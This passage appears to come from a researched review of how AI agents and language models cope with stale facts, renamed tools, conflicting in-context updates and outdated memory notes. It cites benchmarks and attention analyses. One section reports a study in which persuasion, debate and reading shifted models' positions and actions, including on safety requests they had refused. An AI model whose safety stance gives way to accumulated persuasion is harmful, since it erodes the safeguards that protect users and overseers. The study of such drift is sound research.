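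Letting the models reason before they answered brought little or no improvement. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning passages from Qwen3 models contained a timestamp, and only 9 to 16% contained any word about time. The smaller models also acted against their own conclusions. In 25% of cases, Qwen3 1.7B decided to answer directly but then called a tool, and these calls made up 61% of its unnecessary ones. Larger versions rarely did this.

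A general reminder in the prompt to consider the elapsed time had almost no effect. Example rules about when to call a tool clearly improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Further training worked much better. Five open models of up to 8 billion parameters all improved greatly after being trained to prefer the response that people had chosen. Training used 50 scenarios and testing used the other 26, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

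These scores measure agreement with human voters, who were guessing how fast things change and how serious a mistake would be. Nobody checked whether the hotel room or the share price had changed. An agent that applied the recheck rule with accurate rates of change might be right to disagree with the voters. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the 65% limit may no longer hold.

*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to give a model the elapsed time without putting it in the text. Software fed the number of seconds into the internal activity of a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, through a few parts that the researchers had added and trained. The model had to decide, for example, whether a stored result had expired or a background job had finished. It was right in 93.1% of cases, compared with 55.1% without the time and 33.2% when the researchers shuffled the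 times between questions.

If the model receives the time through a separate channel, a user or a web page can't overwrite it with a false date. But a model trained with ordinary timestamps in the prompt did even better, at 98.9%. The model with the separate channel also got only 50.7% correct on a type of decision left out of its training, when a usage quota would reset. For simple expiry checks, Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code, which is more transparent and reliable than either model.

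### Tools that change without notice

An agent can also learn that something has changed when an action gives an unexpected result. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents use such evidence. It gave 28 tools random names, so an agent had to discover by trial what each one did. Every run had five tasks of up to 100 actions each. Between tasks, the software reassigned the names of seven tools without telling the agent. A call counted as outdated if the agent used a name that no longer belonged to the tool it wanted.

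| Model | Runs completed, names fixed | Runs completed, names reassigned | Actions per completed run, fixed and reassigned | Outdated calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 55% | 25% | 130, 203 | 3.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90% | 81, 152 | 2.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 116, 194 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 90% | 95, 163 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | none completed | 0.02 |

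The number of outdated calls is hard to interpret on its own. GPT-5.4 Mini made almost none because it gave up early, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 made more than two per task and still completed every run. The first outdated call is often unavoidable because it is how the agent learns of the change, but repeating it is wasteful. With only 20 runs per model, the difference between 90% and 100% completion is two runs.

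The better models recovered, but by trying many tools. Toh and colleagues describe a way to recover with fewer calls. Suppose the name that used to read files now tests a network connection. The agent looks up the network tool's old name and calls it next, since that name must now belong to another tool. It repeats this until it finds the file reader. Because the software moved the seven names in a ring, this takes at most six extra calls, compared with an average of 14 for a random search.

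Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 didn't consistently find this method, and more reasoning mainly led to more searching. However, they had successfully used only 21 or 22 of the 28 tools by the end of the first task, so gaps in their records could have kept them from tracing all the name changes. Real software updates also don't rotate names among tools in a cycle, but an unexpected result still often shows what else in the agent's notes is now wrong.

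A stored record of what an agent has learned about its tools helps only if the agent corrects it. Giving agents such a record reduced outdated calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B, but increased them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

When the researchers combined the reassigned names with random failures and tight time limits, Claude Sonnet 5 made 5.32 outdated calls per task and completed none of its runs. A random failure looks much like a failure caused by a changed tool, but the right response to a random failure is to try the call again. Averaged over 15 models, completion fell from 93% with ordinary tool names to 3% in this hardest version. Most of that drop has little to do with the reassignment, because hiding the names alone reduced completion to 32%.

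### Choosing what to check on a limited budget

An agent usually discovers that a tool name is wrong the first time it calls the tool, but it may not discover an error in a note until after the damage is done. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a test in which an agent inherits one-line notes and can look up the sources of only some of them. A note reads the same whether or not a newer record has replaced its source, so the agent can find the correction only by using one of its lookups on that note.

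Wu and colleagues studied how to use such a budget. Their agent, which ran on Qwen3 8B, took 2,000 steps in a simulated world. It started with 26 true notes, but paths then closed and prices changed without notice. When it never rechecked its notes, the agent succeeded in 85.8% of the steps that relied on a note that was still true and 6.3% of the steps that relied on a note that had become false.

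Their method adds something that the basic rule leaves out, which is that the agent can stop using a doubtful note. Let $q$ be the chance that the note is false, $\ell$ the loss from using it when it is false, and $g$ the benefit lost by ignoring it when it is true. The value of a check is:

$$V(q)=\min\{\,q\,\ell,\;(1-q)\,g\,\}$$

A check prevents the loss $\ell$ with probability $q$ if the agent still trusts the note, and restores the benefit $g$ with probability $1-q$ if the agent has stopped using it. The value of a check is therefore zero when the agent is certain that the note is still correct or certain that it isn't, and highest somewhere in between.

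Suppose an agent has a note about a shortcut. Relying on the note loses €100 if it is false and gains €25 if it is true, and checking it costs €5. Checking is worthwhile while $q$, the probability that the note is false, is between 5% and 80%. If shortcuts change every 30 days on average, $q$ is in that range from 1.5 to 48 days after the last check. After 48 days, the agent should drop the note without checking it. The same wouldn't be true of Ines's timetable, because looking it up also gives her the new times, which she needs anyway.

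ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the note and how long the result of the check will stay useful. It then compares the value per action with a threshold that rises when the budget is tight. Whenever a task takes the agent past a path mentioned in a note, ERRAND also records whether the path is open, so the budget goes to notes that ordinary work doesn't test.

With at most 12 checking actions per 100 steps, ERRAND succeeded in 71.9% of the relevant steps. Immediately checking every doubtful note, up to the same limit, gave 61.9%, and never checking gave 51.1%. Without a limit, ERRAND used 11.0% of all steps for checks, while immediate checking used 70.7%. Unlimited immediate checking still finished 4.5 points behind the limited version of ERRAND, which had more steps left for the tasks.

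The advantage was only about 2 points when Wu and colleagues counted just the steps where the agent used a note. It also shrank to about 2 points overall with a smaller 4-billion-parameter model. The test world suits the method, because each fact has only two states and is easy to check once the agent gets to the right place.

Even so, performance in the experiments depended heavily on the estimated rates. Replacing ERRAND's estimates of staleness with uncalibrated ones lowered its score by 13 points, more than removing any other part did. Assuming that facts never become true again lowered it by 5 points. A fixed schedule based on published figures for how fast facts change scored 68.3% when those figures were right, but 46.7% when the simulated world no longer matched them. ERRAND scored between 66.5 and 69.7% across a tenfold range of rates. A company that uses a fixed schedule should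 therefore record how often its checks find a change and adjust the schedule accordingly.

Ordinary code can handle most of this for the travel assistant. It stores the time of each lookup with the result and, before the assistant acts, applies a rule for when that type of information must be checked again.

| Information | How it changes | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the lighthouse | Practically never | No repeat lookup |
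| The cheap fare | At a published time | Compare the current time with the deadline |
| Saturday's timetable | Every 30 days on average, more often in storms | Look again before booking if the copy is over four minutes old |
| Seats left on the train | Every few minutes | Look again immediately before every booking |

When Ines asks on Friday to book the 09:40, the software detects that the timetable is a day old and fetches it again. This puts the 09:25 departure in the assistant's context before it replies, so the assistant doesn't have to decide whether to check.

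## Revising a value inside one long context

When the assistant fetches the timetable again on Friday, Thursday's copy stays in the context. The assistant now has two departure times for the same train and may still use the old one. That would be an old-value error, in which the model answers with an earlier value of the right variable although the update is in its context. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this error stale binding and introduces a benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), to measure how often models make it and to find out why.

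### One variable with many values

The simplest test is a list of lines that assign numbers to variables. One variable gets a new number several times, and the model has to give that variable's current number. Unrelated lines keep the list the same length however many updates there are, which separates the effect of the updates from the effect of length.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect when the variable had only one value. With two old values before the current one, it was right 91% of the time in lists of 20 lines and 70% in lists of 80. With eight old values, the figures were 51% and 38%. The updates cause the errors, and longer lists make them more frequent. The model failed on 333 of the 900 lists, and 331 of its wrong answers were old values of the right variable. The most common was the value just before the current one, which made up 44% of the old-value answers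 when there were eight old values.

Larger models stay accurate through more updates. GPT-4o got 43 of 50 lists right when the variable had 64 old values. In a separate set of 36 long conversations with 256 old values, it got only 4 right, even when told to reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at length before they answer, got all 36 right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34. So reasoning models have largely overcome the problem for a single value when someone states each change outright.

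Earlier studies made the task harder by updating many variables at once. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older material makes newer material harder to recall. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", and then asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 4 to 40 updates lowered it about as much as going from 40 to 400.

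To rule out length as the cause, the researchers kept the stream the same and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly every time when asked for two categories, but less than 5% of the time when asked for all 46. An operator may therefore gain a lot by asking for a few values at a time. Telling the models that earlier entries were outdated hardly helped.

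Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first or the latest value of a category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Over half of the errors on the latest value were earlier values of the same category, and most of the rest were missing answers.

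Individual models differ widely from these averages. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 170 for latest values on a score that combines all the update counts and has a maximum of about 188. The early reasoning model o1 reached only 22, although it had the top score for first values. GPT-5 scored about half as high for latest values as for first ones. Since GPT-5 solved every one-variable conversation in CICM, keeping many variables apart is probably a large part of the difficulty.

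The studies also differ in which old value models return by mistake. With few updates, the wrong answers that Chattaraj and Raj collected tended to come from early in the stream, whereas Qwen2.5-7B tended to return the most recent old value. The two tests arrange their updates differently, so neither pattern is a general rule.

### Rebuilding the current state from a log

Even strong reasoning models failed when each update depended on the one before. Guo and colleagues wrote logs for a warehouse and a software release system. Each system has 16 slots, and each slot holds one item. Every log has 2,048 operations, most of which move items between two, three or four slots in a cycle. For instance, one line moves the parcel in slot 11 to slot 1, slot 1's parcel to slot 7, slot 7's to slot 12, and slot 12's to slot 11. Some lines describe trial runs or aborted moves, which change nothing. The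 model gets the starting positions, the rules and the whole log, and has to name the item in one slot at the end.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and 13 wrongly, and it reached the output limit of 128,000 tokens on the other nine. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they got a snapshot, a plain statement of which item was in which slot at the end.

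The snapshots show that the models could interpret the question and read off the answer, so the failures came from working out the state. But length could also have contributed, because a snapshot is far shorter than a log. In a pilot with four logs, GPT-5.6 Sol got none right. When the researchers marked every move as cancelled, keeping the logs the same length, it got all four right, so length alone wasn't the obstacle. It also got all four right when they cancelled only the moves that didn't affect the answer. They tried to repeat this test on 40 logs, but their credit ran out after 18 of 80 requests. All 18 answers were correct.

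In one wrong answer, for example, Opus traced the item backwards from the queried slot and got the first 210 steps right. At operation 514, the item in slot 8 had come from slot 14, but Opus stayed at slot 8, so the rest of the trace followed the wrong item.

At that rate, a full trace takes about 280 steps. If each step has a 99.8% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is $0.998^{280}$, or 57%. Opus got 58% of its completed answers right. The calculation is rough, but an error rate of 0.2% per step would be enough to explain the result.

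All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot before. This is weak evidence that the fault is the same as in the simple lists. With 16 items and hundreds of moves, nearly every item has been in nearly every slot, so almost any wrong answer would name a previous item. The models had no tools. A short program could replay the log without error, so an agent that can run code should use one.

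A harder version of the log includes pending moves, which take effect only if a later line confirms them. Opus answered correctly on 12 of 17 such logs, compared with 16 of 17 when the same moves appeared in full on the line where they took effect. With so few logs, the difference could be due to chance.

Reasoning models did much better on decisions that depend on revised requirements. Guo and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios in which a model had to book a venue, a caterer and a shuttle, or schedule two sessions, after 24 or 96 instructions. Later instructions changed or withdrew earlier ones, and the model had to find the best option under the current requirements. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best option on 88 to 95 of 96 questions. The scoring program could not read the other responses, which were cut off, missing or in the wrong format.

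In the decision tasks, a new instruction states the new requirement, so the model only has to find the latest one that applies. In the logs, it has to calculate each state from the one before. Ines's two timetables are more like the decision tasks, because the newer copy states the new departure time in full. A current reasoning model should usually handle the timetables correctly, but a company may run a smaller or faster model to save money.

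### How old values compete with the current one

To explain the errors in small models, Guo and colleagues looked at attention. Each layer has several attention heads. At the position where the model is about to answer, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier token. The head converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, then copies information from each token in proportion to its weight.

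Suppose a variable's current value has the score $s_c$ and its $k$ old values have the scores $s_1$ to $s_k$. Leaving all other text aside, the weight of the current value is:

$$a_c=\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c}+\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{s_j}}$$

The table shows the weights when the current value scores 2 and every old value scores 1.

| Old values | Weight of the current value | Weight of all old values together | Weight of each old value |
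|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 48% | 52% | 17% |
| 8 | 25% | 75% | 9% |

The current value's score stays the same, but its weight falls as old values accumulate. An ordinary model has no step that removes them. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that every stored entry takes part in every attention computation.

In the simplified one-layer model that Guo and colleagues analyse, the chance of answering with a value equals its weight, so with eight old values the model would answer with an old one 75% of the time. The real models in their main experiments always chose the most probable token instead. In the table, the current value still outweighs each old value, so a model that picked the value with the most weight would be right. Such a model would give an old value only if that value scored higher than the current one.

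This becomes more likely with more old values. If each has an independent 10% chance of outscoring the current value, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one old value, 27% with three and 57% with eight.

An old value can score higher than the current one partly because of its position. Many models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, which makes the score rise and fall with distance like a sum of waves. With a single wave that has a period of ten tokens, the score at distance $d$ is $\cos(2\pi d/10)$. If the current value is 1 token back and the old value is 5 tokens back, their scores are 0.81 and −1, so the current value gets about six times as much attention. After five more tokens, the distances are 6 and 10, the scores are −0.81 and 1, and the old value gets about six times as much attention instead. Real heads combine many waves and can learn other signs of order,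 so this reversal isn't inevitable, but the encoding doesn't guarantee that the newer value scores higher.

### Evidence from inside the models

When a model gives an old value, the new one can still be recoverable from its internal activity. Guo and colleagues tested whether models lose the new value, using 1,200 dialogues about preferences in food, music and ways of learning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the point where it answers, to identify the current value among 21 possible ones. When the models gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 85% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 3 to 6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The probe can't show whether the model would normally use that information.

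The researchers then measured how much attention went to the old values. If $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{current}}$ are the total weights on the old and current values, the old-value share is:

$$\rho_{\text{old}}=\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}}+A_{\text{current}}}$$

After adjustment for length, the share of Qwen's attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when it gave an old value than when it answered correctly. Guo and colleagues call this shift attention drift. In Llama, the gap was only 1.2 points and could be due to chance. Conflicting updates moved attention towards old values in five models, even when the models answered correctly. Attention drift may therefore contribute to errors without being enough to cause one.

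Replacing parts of the computation gives stronger evidence of a cause. For each of 120 prompts that Qwen got wrong, the researchers made a matching prompt that it got right, by renaming the variable in the earlier lines so that it had no old values. They copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured $g$, the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one:

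$$R=100\times\frac{g_{\text{replaced}}-g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}}-g_{\text{failed}}}$$

An $R$ of 100 means the replacement fully restored the successful result. Copying the old values' keys gave 49, while copying the current value's key gave −21, which moved the model further towards the old answer. So the error came largely from how well the old values matched the query. Copying the internal activity of late layers gave 78, but this is less informative because that activity may already contain the answer.

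In one head of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the current value scored 1.86 higher than the highest-scoring old value when the model was right, and 6.31 lower when it gave an old value. This fits the condition that some old value must outscore the current one for this error to occur. Removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of the errors, compared with 9% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

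Later text can also undo a successful update in this model. Replacing the update's key corrected 93% of errors when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, which mentioned the old value again, came in between.

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) found a similar pattern in eight open models that searched databases for users, for example to find a restaurant. After a user changed a requirement, probes could read both the old and the new value at the places where the user had stated them. Blocking the model's access to either place changed its preference between the two values. Immediately after the update, the new statement had more influence in all eight models. Four turns later, the old statement had more influence in four models, and there was no detectable difference in the other four.

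In those conversations, Qwen2.5-7B left 687 requirements out of its database searches. In 38 cases, the measurements suggested that it would have chosen a competing value. In 197, it appeared to have the right value but didn't put it in the search. In 230, there was little sign that it was treating the requirement as active, and the remaining 222 were unclear. Choosing better between old and new values would therefore correct only a small part of these omissions.

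### Getting the current value into the answer

If attention to old values causes the error, shifting attention to the current value should correct it. Guo and colleagues used a program to find the current and old values in each dialogue. They added an amount $\beta$ to the current value's scores in selected heads and subtracted it from the old values' scores. In the earlier example with eight old values, a $\beta$ of 1 raises the current value's score from 2 to 3 and lowers each old value's score from 1 to 0, which increases the current value's weight from 25% to 72%.

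For comparison, they left attention unchanged and inserted a reminder of the current value before the question. The table shows the share of 960 test dialogues that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
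| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41% | 42% | 99% |

For the first five models, the software chose $\beta$ separately for each dialogue. The last two used a fixed $\beta$, which barely helped the largest model. At least 98% of previously correct answers stayed correct. Redirecting randomly chosen heads didn't help, so the gain came from the heads the researchers had selected.

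This method is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical fix for operators. The program has to identify the current value first, and could then answer the question itself. The method also needs access to the model's internal computations, which companies don't offer for most commercial models. A reminder doesn't need that access and worked better in four of the seven models, but even with a reminder, about a third of the Llama models' answers were wrong.

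The low scores in the first column are partly due to the wording of the dialogues. In half of them, the user later mentions an old choice by saying "I am still thinking about" it, which could sound like a change of mind. When the researchers instead had the user say that the choice was no longer current, the share of answers in those dialogues that gave the old value fell from 85% to 26% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19% to 0% for GPT-4o.

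A mention of an old value can mislead a model when it is close to the question, even if the mention is clearly obsolete. When such a mention was moved from far away to within a few messages of the question, Qwen gave the old value in 37% of its answers, up from 15%. GPT-4o did not give the old value in either case.

Brief reasoning sometimes helps. Qwen2.5-7B did better on lists of 80 lines when asked to identify the latest assignment in one sentence before answering, while just allowing it a longer answer made no difference. With 256 old values, the sentence of reasoning raised GPT-4o's score only from 3 to 4 out of 36.

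A snapshot is the most reliable repair in these experiments, if something other than the model can produce it. In the four pilot logs, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered every question correctly when an accurate snapshot of the slots appeared before the last 512 operations, even with the earlier log still in the context. Without the snapshot, Sol had got none right and DeepSeek two. Long-running software could insert one at regular intervals.

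A snapshot should normally leave out the old value. In *When Old Facts Return*, a small model answered 95% of 130 questions correctly when the statements gave only the current value, and 85% when they also gave the old one, in the form "was A; is now B". The study is small, but the result is consistent with the effect of obsolete mentions in CICM. The dated line that the railway company added to its old quay page is useful when a customer asks about a past journey, but the software can leave that page out when the question is about next Saturday.

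The software also has to decide which value is current, and the order in which values appear may not be enough. Suppose its records show 09:40, then 09:25, then 09:40 again. The railway may have moved the train back, or the software may have read Thursday's file a second time. *When Old Facts Return* shows that no rule based only on the order of values can be right in both cases. A memory system that always accepted the latest reading answered 98.5% of questions correctly at first, but only 10.8% after it reread the old statements. Refusing to restore an old value brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but that rule would also reject a genuine return to 09:40. The timetable data should therefore include both the time of each change and the time the software read it.

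For Ines's booking, the software can replace Thursday's timetable with Friday's instead of adding the new one below it. But her request, which comes just before the assistant's answer, still contains "the 09:40". To prevent confusion, the snapshot can identify the train by its number and list its departure time as 09:25. The assistant should tell her about the change before booking, since she may not want to leave earlier.

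### Changes of opinion when no fact has changed

Accumulated text can also change a model's answer even when it doesn't update any facts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, then asked again after the models had debated the topic with another model, faced ten rounds of persuasion, read long texts or done research online. They also gave the models tasks in which their choice of tool, such as one for booking a vegan restaurant, implied a position.

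The table shows the lowest and highest shares of changed answers and actions among the models. Four models took part in the debates and persuasion, and six in the reading and research.

| Activity | Stated positions that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 24–55% | 18–41% |
| Persuasion | 24–73% | 19–43% |
| Reading | 7–27% | 9–26% |
| Research | 2–11% | 8–25% |

GPT-5 changed its stated position most often in debate and under persuasion, and Grok 4 did so most often after reading. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the debates and persuasion concerned moral dilemmas and safety questions, while the reading and research concerned politics. The researchers also chose safety requests on which models already disagreed, with one accepting and another refusing. Some of the smallest changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

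The model's stated positions mostly changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, but its actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. An operator who only asks the model for its opinion could therefore miss a later change in what it does.

To test whether particular passages caused the changes in position, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each question. In a test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases, and it still did so after they removed the 200 most relevant sentences. For DeepSeek V3.1, the share fell from 17% to 7%, a difference of only three of the 30 cases. Geng and colleagues suggest that a text's overall framing matters more than the specific information in it. They identified relevant sentences by similarity of meaning, so they could have missed passages that influenced the answer less directly.

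A model can have good reason to change its position, since a debate can provide a good argument and moral questions have no answer key. But if a travel assistant recommends the ferry to Ines in the morning and a bus in the afternoon, although prices, times and her wishes are the same, the difference may come from an article it read in between. The software can check for this by asking the model the same question in a fresh context that contains only Ines's wishes and a snapshot of the current facts. If the two recommendations differ, the assistant should be able to point to a fact or an argument that justifies the change.

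## Revising what is remembered from earlier conversations

Since 11 May, the travel assistant has had a note that Ines travels with a bicycle. In August, she asks it about tram passes and mentions that a neighbour has bought her old bike. She doesn't add that she no longer needs trains with bicycle space, and she may not know the note exists. In the lists and logs that Guo and colleagues used, each update specified what it changed. Here the assistant has to recognise an ordinary remark as an update, then find the notes it affects.

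Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, use the term "implicit conflict" for cases where a later remark makes an earlier one false without directly contradicting it. In their main example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. The user doesn't mention cycling the second time, but an assistant that remembers both remarks should stop suggesting it.

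The definition has two conditions. Suppose an old remark supports a belief $v$, such as "the user cycles to work", and $K$ stands for general knowledge about the world. The new remark $m_n$ must rule out the belief when combined with that knowledge:

$$m_n \models_K \neg v$$

In addition, no message after the old remark may openly negate or correct the belief. "I've stopped cycling" would make the conflict explicit.

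In a same-attribute conflict, both remarks concern the same fact about the user. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a dependent-attribute conflict, the new remark changes a fact that another fact depends on. For example, a broken leg changes the user's health, which limits how they can get to work. This kind is harder because no message states the link.

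### Three questions about a broken leg

Language models wrote pairs of remarks like these, and the researchers reviewed them by hand, editing some and discarding others. The final set has 400 pairs, 200 of each type. Software placed the two remarks in each pair in separate conversations among 48 unrelated ones, making a history of about 150,000 tokens. The model under test then answered three questions about each pair, 1,200 in all, with a fresh call for every question.

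| Question | Example | What a passing answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does the user still cycle to work? | Recognises that this may no longer be true |
| Assumes the old state | The user cycles every day, so can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Rejects the assumption or takes the injury into account |
| Open request | How should I get to work this week? | Fits the plan to the injury without a reminder |

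The next table shows the percentage of answers that passed. The first number in each pair is for same-attribute conflicts and the second is for dependent-attribute conflicts. The last two rows show memory programs that ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct | Assumes the old state | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92, 69 | 30, 14 | 71, 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76, 42 | 4, 3.5 | 39, 23 | 31.3 |
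| GPT-5.4 | 35, 9 | 2, 2 | 29, 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30, 9.5 | 0, 0 | 11, 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5, 21.5 | 1, 0.5 | 23.5, 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91, 89 | 78, 75 | 32, 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without added software, recognised 92% of the same-attribute changes when asked directly. When the question assumed the old state, it passed only 30% of the time. The model could evidently find the change, but it usually accepted the user's outdated assumption.

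Some of those failures may be harmless. A bicycle still needs maintenance while its owner's leg heals, so a helpful maintenance plan that doesn't mention the injury would fail the test but do little harm. Ignoring the injury would not be harmless if the user asked for a scenic cycling route to work tomorrow.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the test questions, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. People who checked 240 of the grades agreed with 97% of those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95% of those for GPT-5.4, so biased grading can't explain the 40-point gap between the two models. The grader was slightly too strict on open requests, where it rejected 7 of the 42 answers that people accepted.

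These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and there is little evidence on later ones. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) ran the newer Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 39.5% on all 400 pairs. But they gave it about 5,700 tokens of retrieved excerpts instead of the full history, and the excerpts contained both remarks only about 58% of the time. The score therefore doesn't show whether newer models have improved at the original task.

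### Old and new notes side by side

Memory software is supposed to give the model only the stored notes that seem relevant to a question, so that it doesn't have to search a long history. Chao and colleagues tested five existing programs, all running on GPT-4o-mini. LightMem scored 17.8%, about twice the score of the model alone, which had read a shortened history that always included both remarks. The other four (Zep, LiCoMemory, A-mem and Mem0) scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, slightly below the model alone.

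When a new remark arrived, LightMem looked up the three closest existing notes. According to its records, these included the outdated note in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated notes for an update. It therefore marked about 2% of all outdated notes, so in nearly every case the old and new notes both stayed in the store with equal standing.

For direct questions, the program retrieved the new evidence among its top 20 notes 77.5% of the time. But it ranked the old note first in 88.2% of cases and the new one first in 5.2%, probably because a question about cycling resembles a note about cycling more than a note about a broken leg. Even when the new evidence was in the context, the model failed 56% of the direct questions, 99% of the questions that assumed the old state still held, and 79% of the open requests.

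In one case, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, the model correctly answered that the user now lived in Austin. When it was then asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, the old Seattle note ranked first, the best note about Austin ranked tenth, and the model recommended places in Seattle.

Chao and colleagues ran this test with GPT-4o-mini, which was already old, and memory programs can do much better with a stronger model and an easier task. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), GPT-5.6 answered questions from the notes of six programs after fairly short episodes. It got 95.5% right with A-mem, which had the lowest score of the five programs on STALE, and 42.8% with Mem0. *EMIR²* (2026) reports that six programs correctly answered 12 to 50% of the questions about facts that had changed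 on another test, MemConflict. A program's score on one such test is therefore a poor guide to how it will do with a different model or less obvious changes.

### Settling the conflict when the new remark arrives

LightMem left it to the model to choose between the notes when a question came. Chao and colleagues built a program called CUPMEM that makes this decision earlier, when it stores the new remark. With the broken leg, it works as follows:

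1. It extracts the new fact and files it under "health and mobility", one of ten areas of the user's life.
2. It asks a model which other areas the change could affect. An injury could affect "routine and transport", so it collects the notes there as well, including the one about cycling. A limited search of the remaining notes follows.
3. A model decides whether each old note still stands, needs replacing or belongs in an archive. If the old note is no longer safe to use but the new state is unclear, the program marks the current state as unknown. The injury shows that the user probably isn't cycling, for example, but not whether the user takes a bus or works from home.
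4. When a question comes, the program checks its assumptions against these decisions and answers only from notes that are still active.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was largest on questions that assumed the old state, none of which the model had passed without CUPMEM. CUPMEM cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with about 2 cents for LightMem.

An important part of revising memory is probably checking notes on subjects that the new remark doesn't mention. *ConvMemory v3* (2026) used artificial chains of notes in which each note depended on the one before. Checking each note directly against the update caught 6 to 11% of the notes that had become invalid, while a program that followed the links it had learned between notes caught 68 to 80%.

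Settling the conflict beforehand also helps very small models. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a calendar entry with the current meeting room and a stored note with an old one. When software resolved the conflict first, all four chose the right room almost every time. Without this step, the 8B model always ignored a plain outdated note. But when the note was dated later than the calendar entry, the model followed it 56 percentage points more often, on average across versions of the prompt.

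A date just one day later was enough to cause the jump, and labelling the text as stored notes removed it. Memory software that rewrites its notes overnight should therefore keep the date of the user's original remark. If it dates each note to the day of the rewrite, a fact from May can look newer than a correction from August.

CUPMEM did much worse on open requests, passing 32% for same-attribute conflicts and 43% for dependent ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 71% and 55% without any memory program. A request for a commute plan doesn't contain an outdated assumption for CUPMEM to block, so the program has to identify the injury as relevant. The model CUPMEM ran on probably accounts for a large part of its low scores. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran CUPMEM with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 adapted dependent-attribute scenarios, and it passed 75% of the open requests.

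### Whether a scorpion proves a move

The answer key for STALE treats each new remark as ruling out the old belief, but some of the remarks are only clues. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples of dependent conflicts, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions that the dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and that they found it in a boot. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could also be on holiday in Arizona.

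Suppose that since the earlier conversation, 2 in 100 such users have moved to the desert and 1 in 100 is visiting it. If both groups are equally likely to find a scorpion, the chance that this user has moved is two in three. That is a good reason for the model to ask whether the user has moved, but not to change the home address it remembers.

The instructions for generating these conflicts encouraged such clues by casting the model as an "award-winning mystery novelist" who hides clues in casual dialogue, though the reviewers did reject pairs with only a loose connection. A cautious answer can pass the direct question, because it only has to recognise that the old belief may be out of date. For an open request, the answer must follow the new state, and the grader fails anything too vague, so an assistant that first asks where the user lives now could fail.

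When stored notes can't settle a conflict, asking the user is often the right response, but models are not very good at it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on such conflicts. The models were better at noticing and diagnosing the conflicts than at expressing suitable uncertainty or asking for clarification.

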